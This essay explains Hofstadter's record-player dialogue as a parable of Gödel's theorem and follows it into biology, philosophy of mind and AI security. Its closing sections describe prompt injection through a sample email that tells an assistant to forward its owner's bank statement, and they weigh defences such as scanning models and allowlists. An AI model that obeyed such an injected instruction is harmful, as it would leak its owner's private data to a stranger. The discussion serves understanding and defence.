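# Hofstadter's Contracrostipunctus: the record player that breaks itself, as a parable of vulnerability

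## What happens in the dialogue?

"Contracrostipunctus" is a short comic dialogue in *Gödel, Escher, Bach: An Eternal Golden Braid*, a 1979 book by the American cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. A Tortoise destroys a Crab's record players, one after another, by bringing him records whose sounds shake the machines to pieces. Hofstadter wrote it to illustrate the logician Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says, roughly, that no consistent set of axioms and rules for arithmetic can prove every true statement about it. Readers have since taken the story as a parable about the inputs that break machines, including AI systems.

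The book won the Pulitzer Prize for General Nonfiction and a National Book Award. It is about how meaning, and in the end a mind, can arise from parts that mean nothing by themselves. Its chapters alternate with dialogues, which usually act out an idea before the next chapter explains it. Several dialogues also copy the form of a piece by Johann Sebastian Bach. For instance, the second half of "Crab Canon" repeats the lines of the first half in reverse order. "Contracrostipunctus" comes just before the chapter on consistency and completeness.

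Hofstadter's two main characters, Achilles and the Tortoise, come from the Greek philosopher Zeno of Elea. Zeno argued that a fast runner can never overtake a slow one with a head start, because each time the fast runner reaches the place where the slow one was, the slow one has moved on. Lewis Carroll reused the pair in 1895 in "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", which Hofstadter reprints near the start of the book. Carroll's Tortoise accepts the premises of a simple argument but not its conclusion. Achilles adds a further premise, that if the earlier ones are true then the conclusion must be, and the Tortoise accepts that too but still won't accept the conclusion. Each new premise leaves room for the same objection. In "Contracrostipunctus", Hofstadter's Tortoise uses a similar tactic against the Crab's hi-fi.

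### The Crab's phonographs

Achilles visits the Tortoise at home and asks about his record collection. The Tortoise says he has lately taken up a specialised kind of music, "music to break phonographs by", and explains how it began.

The Crab had bought his first phonograph and believed the salesman's promise that it could reproduce any sound, so he insisted that it was a Perfect phonograph. The Tortoise disagreed, but he couldn't persuade the Crab and let the matter drop. He later brought the Crab a present, a record of a song he had composed himself, called "I Cannot Be Played on Record Player 1". When the Crab played it, the machine began to vibrate after a few notes and then burst into small pieces, destroying the record too.

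Achilles finds it an amazing coincidence that the record held exactly the sounds that would destroy the phonograph, but the Tortoise had planned it. Before his visit, the Tortoise had gone to the shop, found out the phonograph's make, and written to the manufacturer for a description of its design. He used the description to work out which sounds would shake that phonograph apart, then recorded them. The record is a tailored input, meaning one designed from knowledge of a particular system to make that system fail, and a different phonograph might have played it without harm.

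The Crab blamed the model. He bought a more expensive one, and this time the salesman promised him double his money back if he found a sound it could not reproduce. The Tortoise wrote to the manufacturer again and composed "I Cannot Be Played on Record Player 2", with the same result. The Crab, who now had twice the money, hoped the next model up would do better.

Achilles suggests that the Crab could have bought a low-fidelity phonograph, too crude to reproduce the sounds that would destroy it. The Tortoise agrees that such a machine would survive, but the Crab wanted a phonograph that could play anything, and a crude one cannot. Achilles then states the dilemma himself. A high-fidelity player reproduces sounds accurately, including the ones that destroy it, so there is a record that it cannot play through. A low-fidelity player survives that record only because it reproduces sounds badly,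 so it isn't Perfect either. *Homework #2 Partial Answers*, the answer key to an undergraduate computing course at Loyola Marymount University, explains that a perfect player would have to produce every possible sound, but no player can play the sound that breaks it.

Achilles concludes that all record players are defective, but the Tortoise objects to the word "defective." Record players have limits, he says, and if anything is defective it is the Crab's expectation that they should have none. The Tortoise has refuted only the word "any" in the salesman's promise. Nothing so far implies that the Crab's phonographs were bad, and each would presumably have played his ordinary records for years without the Tortoise's interference.

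After a few more rounds, the Crab guesses how the records work and designs his own machine for the manufacturer to build, which he calls Record Player Omega. A television camera scans each record before it is played. A small computer works out the sounds from the grooves and calculates what they would do to the phonograph in its present form. If they would break it, the computer chooses a new design that the sounds can't break, and a rebuilding unit takes the phonograph apart and reassembles it to that design. Omega then plays the record. This is a cleverer answer than low fidelity, because Omega changes the phonograph that the record was tailored to and gives up no sound.

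Achilles supposes that Omega stopped the Tortoise's tricks. The Tortoise asks in reply whether he knows Gödel's theorem "backwards and forwards". Achilles has never heard of it and guesses that the Tortoise admitted defeat. The Tortoise then notices that it is nearly midnight and says he is sleepy, leaving the story of the phonographs unfinished.

### Goblet G and the acrostic

At the door Achilles remembers that he has brought a present, a glass goblet. The Tortoise is delighted, because he collects goblets and has been searching for a Perfect one, with no flaw in its shape. He names this one Goblet G. Achilles won't tell him where he got it, but says it was made by Bach, who blew glass as a hobby. (Hofstadter invented this hobby as a joke.) The letters B, A, C and H are etched on the inside. The Tortoise sets the goblet on a shelf.

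He then turns from the letters to music. In German notation, B means B flat and H means B natural, so Bach's name spells a four-note melody: B flat, A, C, B natural. Bach used it in the last fugue of *The Art of the Fugue*, which breaks off unfinished soon after the theme appears. The Tortoise adds that the melody is the same when played upside down and backwards. Counting in semitones confirms this, since the tune goes down one, up three, down one. Played backwards, it goes up one, down three, up one, and turning each step upside down restores the original.

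Achilles is sceptical, so the Tortoise fetches a violin and plays B, A, C. As he plays the H, there is a crash behind him, and Goblet G lies in fragments on the floor. The dialogue ends there, in nearly the same words the Tortoise has just used to describe the sudden end of Bach's fugue.

The Tortoise, whose pastime is breaking other people's property with sound, breaks his own goblet with a melody etched into it. The scene leaves unclear whether Achilles meant this to happen. Unlike in the phonograph story, nobody studies a design beforehand. The Tortoise knows how to analyze a phonograph's design, but he had the goblet for a few minutes and didn't think to ask what would shatter it.

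Hofstadter also hid a message in the text. While Achilles and the Tortoise discuss Bach's signature, Achilles mentions that Lewis Carroll used to hide names in the first letters of the lines of his poems, a device called an acrostic. The Tortoise wonders whether a writer of dialogues who composed an acrostic in honour of Bach should embed Bach's name or his own. Hofstadter did both. The first four speeches open with "Heavens", "Oh", "Fine" and "Sebastian", and the initials of all the speeches spell, according to the LMU answer key, "Hofstadter's Contracrostipunctus Acrostically Backwards Spells J.S. Bach". The sentence describes itself, because the initials of its first five words and the J that follows spell J. S. Bach when read backwards. The title joins "acrostic" to "contrapunctus", Bach's word for the fugues of *The Art of the Fugue*.

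A reader can follow every line of the conversation and miss the acrostic, because people reading for sense don't usually attend to the first letters of the lines. The Tortoise's records work in a similar way, because the Crab hears a song in the same vibrations that break his phonograph.

### The end of Omega

Hofstadter returns to the feud about four hundred pages later, in a dialogue called "Edifying Thoughts of a Tobacco Smoker", named after a poem associated with Bach. It covers television cameras pointed at their own screens and viruses that assemble themselves, and the reader also learns what happened to Record Player Omega.

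The Tortoise destroyed Omega. Omega could rebuild its phonograph to suit any record, but one subunit could not rebuild itself. That subunit was a smaller target than a whole record player, but it stayed the same from one record to the next, so the Tortoise could study it and design a record to break it, as he had with Record Player 1.

He then tried a player that assembles itself, modeled on the tobacco mosaic virus, whose separated parts come together again without an outside builder. It failed too. Such a machine seems to have no privileged subunit to attack, but it still has a design, even if no single component controls how that design is carried out.

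The Crab next gives up his original aim of a phonograph that can play every record, and settles for one that survives. The new player checks each record for a label hidden in the Crab's own records, or for the Crab's characteristic style, and rejects any record that has neither. Because it never plays an unfamiliar record, it doesn't have to work out what one would do to it, which was the hard part of Omega's job.

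Like Achilles's low-fidelity player, this machine survives by leaving some sounds unplayed, but the Crab loses much less. A crude phonograph plays everything a little badly, whereas the labelling machine can play the Crab's own collection with full accuracy and refuse only records from outside. But a missing label is poor evidence of danger. The Tortoise tries to slip a harmless, unlabelled record past the machine, which cannot distinguish it from a lethal one because it checks only for the label. The defence also works only until the Tortoise learns to copy the label or imitate the style.

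### Stories that pump intuitions

The phonograph story convinces quickly, perhaps too quickly. By the second explosion Achilles is ready to generalise about all record players, and most readers will agree with him. The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" for stories like this, thought experiments built to make a conclusion feel right. The conclusion then needs checking by other means. In *Intuition Pumps by Daniel C. Dennett*, a review in *Philosophy Now*, Nathaniel Goldberg quotes Dennett's description of them as "little stories designed to provoke a heartfelt, table-thumping intuition".

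Dennett first used the term "intuition pump" to criticize the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols, so well that people outside take his answers for those of a Chinese speaker. He understands nothing he writes, and Searle concluded that a computer running a program understands nothing either. In John Brockman's *Intuition Pumps* (1996), Dennett recalled calling the thought experiment a mere intuition pump and not a proper argument. He added that intuition pumps are fine when people use them correctly, and he counted Plato's cave and Descartes's evil demon among them.

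Hofstadter supplied a way to test them in his reflections on Searle's *Minds, Brains and Programs*, the paper that set out the Chinese room. He and Dennett reprinted the paper in their anthology *The Mind's I* (1981). Hofstadter treats the room as one setting of a machine with five knobs, which control what the simulation is made of, how finely it copies the brain, how large it is, what sort of "demon" carries out the steps, and how fast the demon works. Searle's settings are paper and symbols, the level of concepts, a room, a man, and a very slow pace. At those settings, a reader naturally looks for understanding in the man and finds none.

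Hofstadter then varies the thought experiment, using an example from the philosopher John Haugeland. A woman's neurons can no longer pass signals to one another, but a tiny, immensely fast demon darts around her brain and stimulates each neuron at the right moment. Searle himself said that she still thinks, and he disregarded the demon. Hofstadter enlarges the brain to the size of the Earth and slows the demon to human speed, which makes the setup very similar to the room. He argues that if the woman counted as understanding before, a change of size and speed should not end her understanding.

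Hofstadter was a party to this dispute. His test can show which details the intuition depends on, but not which setting gives the right answer. If changing a detail that ought not to matter reverses the verdict, that detail was producing the verdict. The dispute itself provided a small example. Hofstadter had written of "a few slips" of paper where Searle wrote "bits", and Searle protested in *The New York Review of Books* that this misrepresented his argument. Dennett later replied that if so slight a change could determine whether a thought experiment worked, people ought to know about it.

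The Crab has already varied the phonograph's quality, let it rebuild itself, and finally allowed it to reject a record. Throughout the first dialogue, however, the manufacturer sends the Tortoise the plans, and the plans reveal a sound that would destroy the phonograph and can be put on a record. A real phonograph might have no such sound, or only one far too loud for its own speaker to play. The Tortoise's record would then have been a peculiar song that did no damage.

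## How does a broken record player illustrate Gödel's theorem?

The story assumes that every phonograph has a sound that will destroy it. Gödel proved the corresponding claim for arithmetic by showing how to construct, from the specification of a formal system, a sentence that the system cannot prove.

A formal system consists of axioms, which are strings of symbols to start from, and mechanical rules for deriving further strings. Any string the system can derive is a theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* also requires that a mechanical procedure can decide whether a string is an axiom and whether a step follows the rules, and so whether a sequence of strings is a proof. A system is consistent if it never derives both a statement and its negation. It is complete if, for every statement it can express, it derives either the statement or its negation.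 Since one of the two must be true, an incomplete system fails to derive some true statement.

According to the modern form of Gödel's 1931 theorem, every consistent formal system with at least a small amount of arithmetic is incomplete. Robinson arithmetic, which has seven axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, is enough.

In Chapter IV of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter matches the story to the theorem piece by piece:

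| In the story | In arithmetic |
|---|---|
| Phonograph | Formal system for arithmetic |
| Low-fidelity phonograph | Weak system |
| High-fidelity phonograph | Strong system |
| "Perfect" phonograph | Complete system |
| Plan of the phonograph | Axioms and rules |
| Record | String of symbols |
| Playable record | Theorem |
| Unplayable record | String that is not a theorem |
| Sound | True statement about numbers |
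| Sound the phonograph can reproduce | Theorem, read as a statement about numbers |
| Sound it cannot reproduce | True statement that is not a theorem |
| The title "I Cannot Be Played on Record Player X" | What the Gödel sentence says indirectly: "I cannot be derived in formal system X" |

The Tortoise also tailors each record to one machine, just as a Gödel sentence is built for one system. A different system can prove that sentence, if only by taking it as an axiom. The theorem therefore doesn't show that some truths are beyond all proof, a reading the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as a common misunderstanding.

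### From grooves to vibrations

Hofstadter explains the phonograph's trouble with two successive mappings, the first from grooves to sounds and the second from sounds to vibrations of the phonograph. *How to Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory* (Baek, 2018), an essay on population ethics, reproduces Hofstadter's drawing of them. The drawing's caption points out that the second mapping does not depend on the first, since any nearby sound makes the phonograph vibrate, not just its own. People normally ignore these vibrations because they are too slight to matter.

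Arithmetic has a similar pair. Strings of symbols ordinarily stand for statements about numbers, but numbers can also stand for strings. Hofstadter's formal system, Typographical Number Theory (TNT), gives the symbol 0 the code 666 and the equals sign the code 111, so the string "0=0" has the number 666,111,666. A statement about that number is then, indirectly, a statement about that string.

A proof is a sequence of strings, so it has a number too, and the rules for deriving one string from another become calculations on these numbers. A sequence proves a given string exactly when their two numbers stand in a certain relation. The relation is complicated, but a computer could check it for any two numbers, and arithmetic can express it. So a system built to derive facts about numbers can also describe its own proofs.

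### A number missing from the list

Gödel still needed a sentence that refers to its own number. The sentence can't contain that number, because the numeral would be longer than the sentence. He solved this with a diagonal argument, a method that uses the full description of a list to construct something the list omits. Georg Cantor had used one in 1891 to show that no list contains all the real numbers.

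It works on a list as short as this one:

1. 0.**1**415
2. 0.3**3**33
3. 0.71**8**2
4. 0.414**2**

The first digit of the first number, the second digit of the second, and so on down the diagonal are 1, 3, 8 and 2. Raising each digit by one (a 9 would become 0) gives 0.2493. This number can't be on the list, because it differs from the first entry in the first place, from the second entry in the second place, and so on.

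If someone adds 0.2493 to the list as a fifth entry, each number needs a fifth digit, so we add a zero to the end of each. The new entry becomes 0.24930. The diagonal is now 1, 3, 8, 2, 0, and raising each digit by one gives 0.24931, which is missing from the longer list.

With four decimals anyone could find a missing number by guessing. The diagonal method needs no guessing and works for a list of any length, even an endless one. (With endless decimals the changed digits should avoid 0 and 9, because 0.4999… and 0.5000… are the same number.)

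### The Gödel sentence

We can replace the decimals with formulas that have a blank in them, such as "x is even" or "x is prime". Each formula has a code number, which can go into the formula's own blank. The diagonal consists of the statements formed this way. For example, "x is prime" gives the statement that its own code number is prime.

The counterpart of changing the digits is a formula that denies something about the diagonal. Call it U:

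*The formula with number x, applied to x, has no proof in this system.*

The system can express U, because filling in a blank and checking a proof are both calculations. So U has a number as well. Call it u, and put u in the blank:

*The formula with number u, applied to u, has no proof in this system.*

U is the formula with number u, and applying U to u gives the sentence just written. This sentence, called the Gödel sentence G, therefore states, in effect, that it has no proof in the system.

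Suppose the system proved G. The proof would have a number, and the system could check it by calculation, so it would also prove that G has a proof. But from G it can derive that G has no proof. The system would then have proved both a statement and its negation, which would make it inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, and since that is what G states, G is true.

Consistency alone doesn't rule out a proof of the negation of G. With such a proof, the system would prove that some number codes a proof of G. It could also prove, for each particular number, that it does not code one. These results never include both a statement and its negation, so the system could still be consistent. Gödel therefore had to assume in addition that the system doesn't prove such a combination of statements. In 1936 the logician J. Barkley Rosser found a more elaborate sentence that can be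 neither proved nor disproved as long as the system is consistent. It states, in effect, that for every proof of it there is a proof of its negation with a smaller code number.

The qualifier "in effect" matters because the system proves only that G is true if and only if G has no proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that two statements can match in truth value without meaning the same thing. For instance, any system with enough arithmetic proves both "0=0" and the statement that "0=0" has a proof, so the two are equivalent in the system, but "0=0" is not about proofs. Halbach and Visser's *Self-Reference in Arithmetic I* describes how the properties of supposedly self-referential sentences depend on the choice of coding, the formula that expresses provability, and the way the sentence is constructed. Gödel's argument needs only the equivalence between G and the statement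 that G has no proof. The Tortoise's song titles are a little misleading in this respect, because a record with the same grooves and a different title would break the phonograph just as well.

### Adding what is missing

Adding G to the axioms doesn't make the system complete, as Hofstadter shows in Chapter XV. G is true, so adding it introduces no falsehoods, and the enlarged system proves G in one line. But proofs may now use the new axiom, so "has a proof in this system" describes a different relation between numbers. Repeating the construction with that relation gives a new Gödel sentence, G′, which the enlarged system can't prove. Adding G′ leads to a G″. The same thing happened with the decimals, where each addition changed the diagonal, and with the Crab each time he bought a better phonograph.

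A single rule generates G, G′, G″ and the rest, so we can add them all to the system at once with an axiom schema, a template that stands for infinitely many axioms. Schemas are an accepted part of formal systems. Peano arithmetic, the standard system for whole numbers, has one for induction.

The enlarged system is the counterpart of Record Player Omega, which could rebuild itself to suit any record. The system can prove every Gödel sentence in the series. But the template has a finite description, and a machine can check whether a given string fits it. Proofs in the enlarged system are therefore still checkable, so Gödel's construction still applies and yields a Gödel sentence that the template doesn't cover. Omega was similarly vulnerable because it could not rebuild one of its subunits.

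Logicians call such systems essentially incomplete, meaning that every consistent extension whose axioms a machine can recognise is also incomplete. A system that merely lacks an ordinary axiom, by contrast, can be completed by putting the axiom back.

### What the construction needs

Hofstadter lists three conditions for Gödel's construction, and for each he names the kind of phonograph that fails it.

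The system must be able to express all the statements about numbers that one wants to consider, whether true or false. A system that can't is like a refrigerator rather than a phonograph.

The system must also be able to prove the particular facts that a computer could work out, such as that 7 is prime or that one number codes a proof of the statement coded by another. A system that can't is like Achilles's low-fidelity phonograph. For example, a system with a multiplication sign but no axioms for multiplication would not prove that 2 × 3 = 6. It would escape Gödel's construction but still be incomplete, because it lacks those axioms.

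Finally, a mechanical procedure must be able to recognise the axioms and the correct use of the rules. A system without such a procedure is like a phonograph that hasn't been built yet. For example, taking every true statement of arithmetic as an axiom gives a consistent and complete system, but no mechanical procedure can determine which strings are axioms, so nobody can check a proof in it.

Any consistent system that meets all three conditions is incomplete. Hofstadter stresses that the system's own strength makes it vulnerable, and that a full specification of the system is enough to construct a true sentence it cannot prove. This corresponds to the Tortoise's letter to the manufacturer.

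To be vulnerable, a system needs enough expressive power as well as an exact specification. Presburger arithmetic, which covers the addition of whole numbers but not their multiplication, is exactly specified, yet it is complete. Alfred Tarski showed that a standard formal theory of Euclidean geometry is complete too. By Hofstadter's classification, both are refrigerators, though useful ones. They have no Gödel sentence because they lack the means to describe their own proofs.

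### Henkin's question

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite of a Gödel sentence, a sentence H which states that H has a proof. H is true if it has a proof and false if it doesn't. Neither outcome looks contradictory, and the wording of H doesn't seem to favour either.

In *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, Löb (1955) showed that H always has a proof. He derived this from a more general theorem: if a system proves "if S has a proof, then S" for some statement S, then it proves S. A Henkin sentence H is equivalent, in the system, to the statement that H has a proof. So the system proves "if H has a proof, then H", and by Löb's theorem it proves H.

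The proof of the theorem uses another diagonal sentence, L, which is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then S". If the system proves L, it also proves that L has a proof, and the two together yield S. The system can carry out this reasoning about itself, so it proves "if L has a proof, then S has a proof". By assumption it also proves "if S has a proof, then S". Joining the two gives "if L has a proof, then S", which is equivalent to L. The system therefore proves L, and so it proves S.

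By Löb's theorem, even a sound system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" only for statements S that it already proves. Let S be "0=1". The claim "if 0=1 has a proof, then 0=1" amounts to saying that the system is consistent. If the system proved that claim, it would also prove 0=1. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

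Henkin asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. *The Henkin Sentence* (Halbach and Visser, 2014) traces how this question led to provability logic, the study of what formal systems can prove about their own proofs. The answer suggests that self-reference alone does not break the phonographs. G is unprovable because it asserts that it has no proof. If the Tortoise had instead composed "I Can Be Played on Record Player 1", the corresponding sentence in arithmetic would be provable.

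### Where the analogy strains

Record Player 1 ends up in pieces, but a formal system's Gödel sentence, G, does not damage the system. The system can still prove everything it could before, but it cannot prove G. A computer searching for a proof of G would run forever without finding one or breaking down.

The explosion corresponds to what would happen if the system proved G, which a consistent system never does. Proving G would create a contradiction, and in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction. The system would then prove everything, unlike the ruined phonograph, which plays nothing. Even adding the negation of G as an axiom to a consistent system causes no contradiction, because the system has no proof of G. The new system is consistent but includes a false statement about ordinary whole numbers, and the story has no counterpart for this.

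The physics is a weaker part of the analogy. Lojban's *Goedel's Record Player* (2001), a short retelling on the website of a constructed language, says it is known that every mechanical apparatus has a pitch that will shake it apart if the sound is loud enough. But a phonograph's own speaker may never be loud enough, so someone would have to measure a particular phonograph to find out whether it has a fatal sound. The corresponding step in arithmetic has been proved for every system that meets the conditions, including ones nobody has designed yet. So the story illustrates Gödel's theorem but gives no reason to believe it.

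Baek complains that Hofstadter's explanation is not "precise or thorough". That is fair to the sentence about record players that Baek quotes, a caption to a drawing, but less fair to the book, where several later chapters cover the coding, the proof relation and the self-application that the parable leaves out. Hofstadter could also explain the theorem to mathematicians' satisfaction, since an article on the subject by Hofstadter (1982) won the Mathematical Association of America's 1983 George Pólya Award. Baek's own rough summary, that consistency and completeness cannot coexist in a formal system, is less exact than the book, because Presburger arithmetic is both consistent and complete.

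## How has the story been applied to minds, security and AI?

Hofstadter was the first to apply the phonograph story outside logic. In Chapter XVI of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he compares the phonographs to living cells, and he extends the comparison to the Crab's last defence, a player that accepts only labelled records.

### Cells and viruses

A cell copies a stretch of DNA into messenger RNA, then translates the RNA into proteins. Hofstadter compares the copying to a phonograph turning grooves into sounds, and the translation to those sounds making the phonograph vibrate. Some proteins can cut up or dissolve parts of the cell that made them, so for a given cell there should be a strand of DNA that would make the cell destroy itself before it could replicate the strand. Such a strand is the counterpart of the record "I Cannot Be Played on Record Player X".

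Hofstadter's real example is T4, a virus that attacks the bacterium *E. coli*. T4 attaches to the bacterium and injects its DNA, which the bacterium treats as its own. The resulting proteins break down the bacterium's DNA, copy the virus's DNA and build new viruses. After about half an hour the cell bursts and releases a hundred or more viruses.

The Tortoise's record perishes along with the phonograph, but a cell infected by the virus T4 copies the virus's DNA many times before dying. Hofstadter therefore compares viruses with Henkin's sentence, which asserts that it has a proof and does have one.

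Bacteria have a defence much like the Crab's labels. Some of their enzymes attach methyl groups (one carbon and three hydrogen atoms) to particular sites on the cell's own DNA, and others cut up any strand that lacks these marks. The marks don't stop the cell from reading its DNA, just as a label on a record doesn't change the music. According to *Methylation of DNA*, a review of the chemistry, the marking enzymes recognise only a limited number of sites.

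A virus can acquire the mark if its DNA escapes the cutting enzymes long enough for the cell's own marking enzymes to add methyl groups to it. Its copies can then enter other bacteria of the same strain unharmed. *Methylation of DNA* reports that some viruses also cause the infected cell to make new marking enzymes. The virus T4 instead replaces one of the four bases in its DNA with a modified version that most cutting enzymes can't attack.

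Viruses evolved ways to infect *E. coli* by trial and error, over a very large number of infections, whereas the Tortoise worked from the manufacturer's plans. The bacteria have survived, and their marks still stop many viruses, though some get through.

### Can a human always play the Tortoise?

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, machines and Gödel* (1961) that the human mind is not a machine. In terms of the story, the person in his argument is the Tortoise and the machine is the phonograph.

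Suppose someone claims that Lucas's mind is equivalent to a certain machine. The machine has a definite number of starting assumptions and types of operation, so Lucas can write them down as a formal system. The arithmetical statements that the machine can produce are the theorems of that system. Lucas then constructs the system's Gödel sentence. The machine can't produce it, but Lucas can see that it is true, so he isn't that machine. If his opponent adds the sentence to the machine, the new machine has its own Gödel sentence, and Lucas can repeat the argument.

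Lucas later described his argument as "a schema for constructing a disproof of any plausible mechanist thesis", as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*. One difference between him and a particular machine is enough to refute the claim that the two are equivalent. He didn't conclude that minds are better than machines at everything.

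Hofstadter replies in Chapter XV that people also reach a point where they can't find the next Gödel sentence. One template covers G, G′, G″ and the rest, but the first sentence it misses starts a new series, which needs its own template. Eventually there are templates for series of templates. Mathematicians number these stages with ordinals, which extend counting past infinity. No mechanical rule can name all the ordinals needed, so people occasionally have to invent a new kind of name. Hofstadter argues that the systems will at some stage become too complicated for a given person to find the Gödel sentence, and that person will then have no advantage over the machine.

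Lucas would probably answer that he was discussing what a mind can do in principle, as he did when David Boyer objected that anybody's lifetime output is finite, so a machine could reproduce it. But unlimited time and patience would not guarantee unlimited ingenuity, which is what Hofstadter expects to run out.

Hofstadter also borrows a sentence from the philosopher C. H. Whiteley: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. If he doesn't, the sentence is true and he has failed to assert a truth that everyone else can state. Lucas is then in the same position as the formal systems he claims to outdo. The sentence is less exact than Gödel's, because "consistently assert" isn't defined as precisely as proof is, and Lucas has had defenders on this point. Still, it shows that being unable to assert a particular truth need not mean that someone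 is a machine.

In a short fable in the same chapter, a thinker called Loocus tells a woman that she must be inferior to him because he can see her face and she can't. She points out that she can see his face and he can't. Loocus retorts that what women do isn't really seeing. The joke is aimed at the step from "I can do something to you that you can't do to yourself" to "I am a different kind of thing from you".

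Two other objections are at least as damaging, and the first concerns consistency. A system's Gödel sentence is true only if the system is consistent, so Lucas has to know that the system supposed to represent his mind is consistent. Without that knowledge, he can establish only "if this system is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true", and a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove that conditional about itself. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this problem with Lucas before the 1961 article appeared.

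Lucas replied that people do contradict themselves, but that "our inconsistencies are mistakes rather than set policies". When people notice a contradiction they give up one side of it, whereas an inconsistent machine would go on affirming both. That is a fair description of how people argue, but it doesn't prove that human reasoning contains no hidden contradiction, and his argument needs a proof or something close to it.

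The philosopher Paul Benacerraf made the other objection in 1967. Constructing a Gödel sentence requires understanding the system's rules, and if a human mind follows rules, they may be too complicated for any human to understand well enough. Lucas could then be a machine that cannot find its own Gödel sentence. The Tortoise could write to the record player's manufacturer, but nobody can send Lucas the plans of his own mind. Lucas answered that other mathematicians, and computers, could help him, thereby conceding that finding the sentence may be too hard for one person.

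A computer can also play the Tortoise's role, because working out a Gödel sentence from another computer's axioms and rules is a mechanical procedure. The Tortoise had the advantage because he had the phonograph's plans, while the phonograph contained no information about him.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and 1994, adding that human understanding depends on quantum processes in the brain. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) calls the argument's conclusion about AI incorrect and says that most experts agree. He notes that current models discuss Gödel's theorem better than most people do. Lucas could accept that observation, since he claimed only that each machine misses something, but it leaves his argument of little use for predicting what machines will be able to do.

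### A song that crashed laptops

In August 2022 Raymond Chen, a Microsoft engineer who writes about the history of Windows, published a story much closer to Hofstadter's record player than the examples of cells and minds are. A colleague who had worked on Windows XP support told him that a major computer manufacturer had found that the music video for Janet Jackson's "Rhythm Nation" crashed some of its laptops.

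The manufacturer discovered that the video also crashed some competitors' laptops, and that it could crash a laptop near the one playing it. The song contained a resonant frequency of a hard drive that several manufacturers used, at which the drive vibrates especially strongly. The vibrations disturbed the drive and crashed the computer.

The manufacturer added a filter to the laptop's sound system that detected the dangerous frequencies and removed them during playback. Like Achilles's low-fidelity phonograph, the laptop keeps working because it reproduces the song slightly less accurately, but the filter removes such a narrow range of sound that few listeners would notice. The filter doesn't protect the laptop from the same frequencies played by another laptop on the same desk.

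Chen heard the story second-hand and named neither the manufacturer nor the drive, so it is an anecdote, though a physically plausible one. The parable assumes that a machine can be broken by a sound quiet enough for its own speakers to play, and Chen's story describes such a machine. But nobody designed the song to match the drive, since Jackson released it in 1989, well before those laptops existed. The match was a coincidence, as Achilles first supposed in the Crab's case.

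### Music to break models by

Hofstadter used the phonographs to discuss logic and biology. Matt Hodges's August 2025 essay "Music to Break Models By", whose title adapts the Tortoise's name for his hobby, applies the story most fully to AI security.

Hodges compares the Tortoise's record to a prompt injection, which is text placed in material an AI model reads that the model treats as an instruction. For example, an AI assistant might be able to read its owner's email and send replies. A stranger could send a message that contains an instruction to forward the owner's latest bank statement to a certain address. The owner only wanted a summary of the day's mail, but the assistant may follow the stranger's instruction. Language Log's *Prompt Injections into ChatGPT* explains that the technique exploits the model's training to follow instructions.

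In this reading, fidelity corresponds to capability. A simple spam filter that counts suspicious words can't forward a bank statement, however cleverly the stranger writes the message. The assistant can, because it understands instructions in ordinary language and has the means to act on them, so the same abilities that make it useful also make it vulnerable.

The analogy is imperfect, because a phonograph that reproduces sounds more accurately gains no ability to judge them, while a more capable model might get better at detecting that a stranger's email has no authority to give it orders. Greater capability can therefore make a model more vulnerable in some ways and less in others, and only tests can show which effect is larger in a given model.

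The AI counterpart of Record Player Omega is a system that scans each input and simulates its effects before the main model acts on it. For example, a second model could read the stranger's email first and predict what the assistant would do. This system has the same weakness that destroyed Omega, because the second model also has to read the email and the stranger can write a message that misleads it too.

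Hodges compares the Crab's labels to provenance checks, which establish where an input came from, and to allowlists, which admit only approved sources. For example, the assistant might act only on messages from the owner's colleagues. It would then ignore a harmless request from a new customer, much as the Crab's machine refused the Tortoise's harmless record. It would still be exposed if an attacker took over a colleague's account or a colleague innocently forwarded the stranger's message. Similarly, a virus that has picked up the right methyl groups gets into a bacterium.

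Hodges concludes, as the Crab eventually did, that survival is a more realistic aim than handling every possible input safely. For the email assistant, this could mean asking the owner before sending anything to a new address. A hostile message might still fool the model, but it would do less harm.

The comparison is useful as a checklist of defences and their drawbacks, but it is less accurate about the damage. After a successful prompt injection, the assistant keeps working, perhaps very well, but for the attacker, whereas the record player shakes itself to pieces. T4 is a closer match here because it takes over the cell's machinery and puts it to work.

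Few other writings about AI explicitly use the dialogue. Hodges's essay seems to be the only published piece that develops the record player as a model of attacks on AI. A reader's comment on the LessWrong forum post *Goedel Escher Bach in the Age of LLMs* mentions "Contracrostipunctus" in connection with language models that might hide messages in their output, but it discusses the acrostic and not the phonographs. Another LessWrong piece, *The Tortoise and the Language Model*, is a fable from August 2025 in which Achilles and the Tortoise ask the AI model Claude about its knowledge of itself.

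### Is a prompt injection a diagonal argument?

Hodges also claims that prompts of this kind resemble diagonalization, the method Gödel used to build his sentence. The comparison has some merit, because under Gödel's coding a number is both a quantity and the code of a string. Similarly, text given to a language model, such as an email, can be both material to summarise and an instruction to carry out.

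The resemblance weakens after that. A Gödel sentence in effect describes itself, but the stranger's email doesn't need to refer to itself or the assistant, and could be an instruction about a bank statement, such as "Forward the latest bank statement."

Tailoring an input to a system is different from self-reference. Researchers who attack image classifiers often use a classifier's internal workings to calculate which tiny changes to the pixels will push it towards a wrong answer. A picture of a cat altered this way is closely tailored to that classifier, but it still depicts only a cat. The sentence "this sentence has five words" refers to itself but is harmless. A Gödel sentence combines tailoring and self-reference, because it is built from one system's rules and describes its own status under them.

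A simpler explanation of prompt injection is that language models mix instructions with data. The owner's request and the stranger's email reach the model as one sequence of text. Developers can mark where each part begins and train the model to follow only the owner's instructions, but this training produces a tendency that an unusual message may override.

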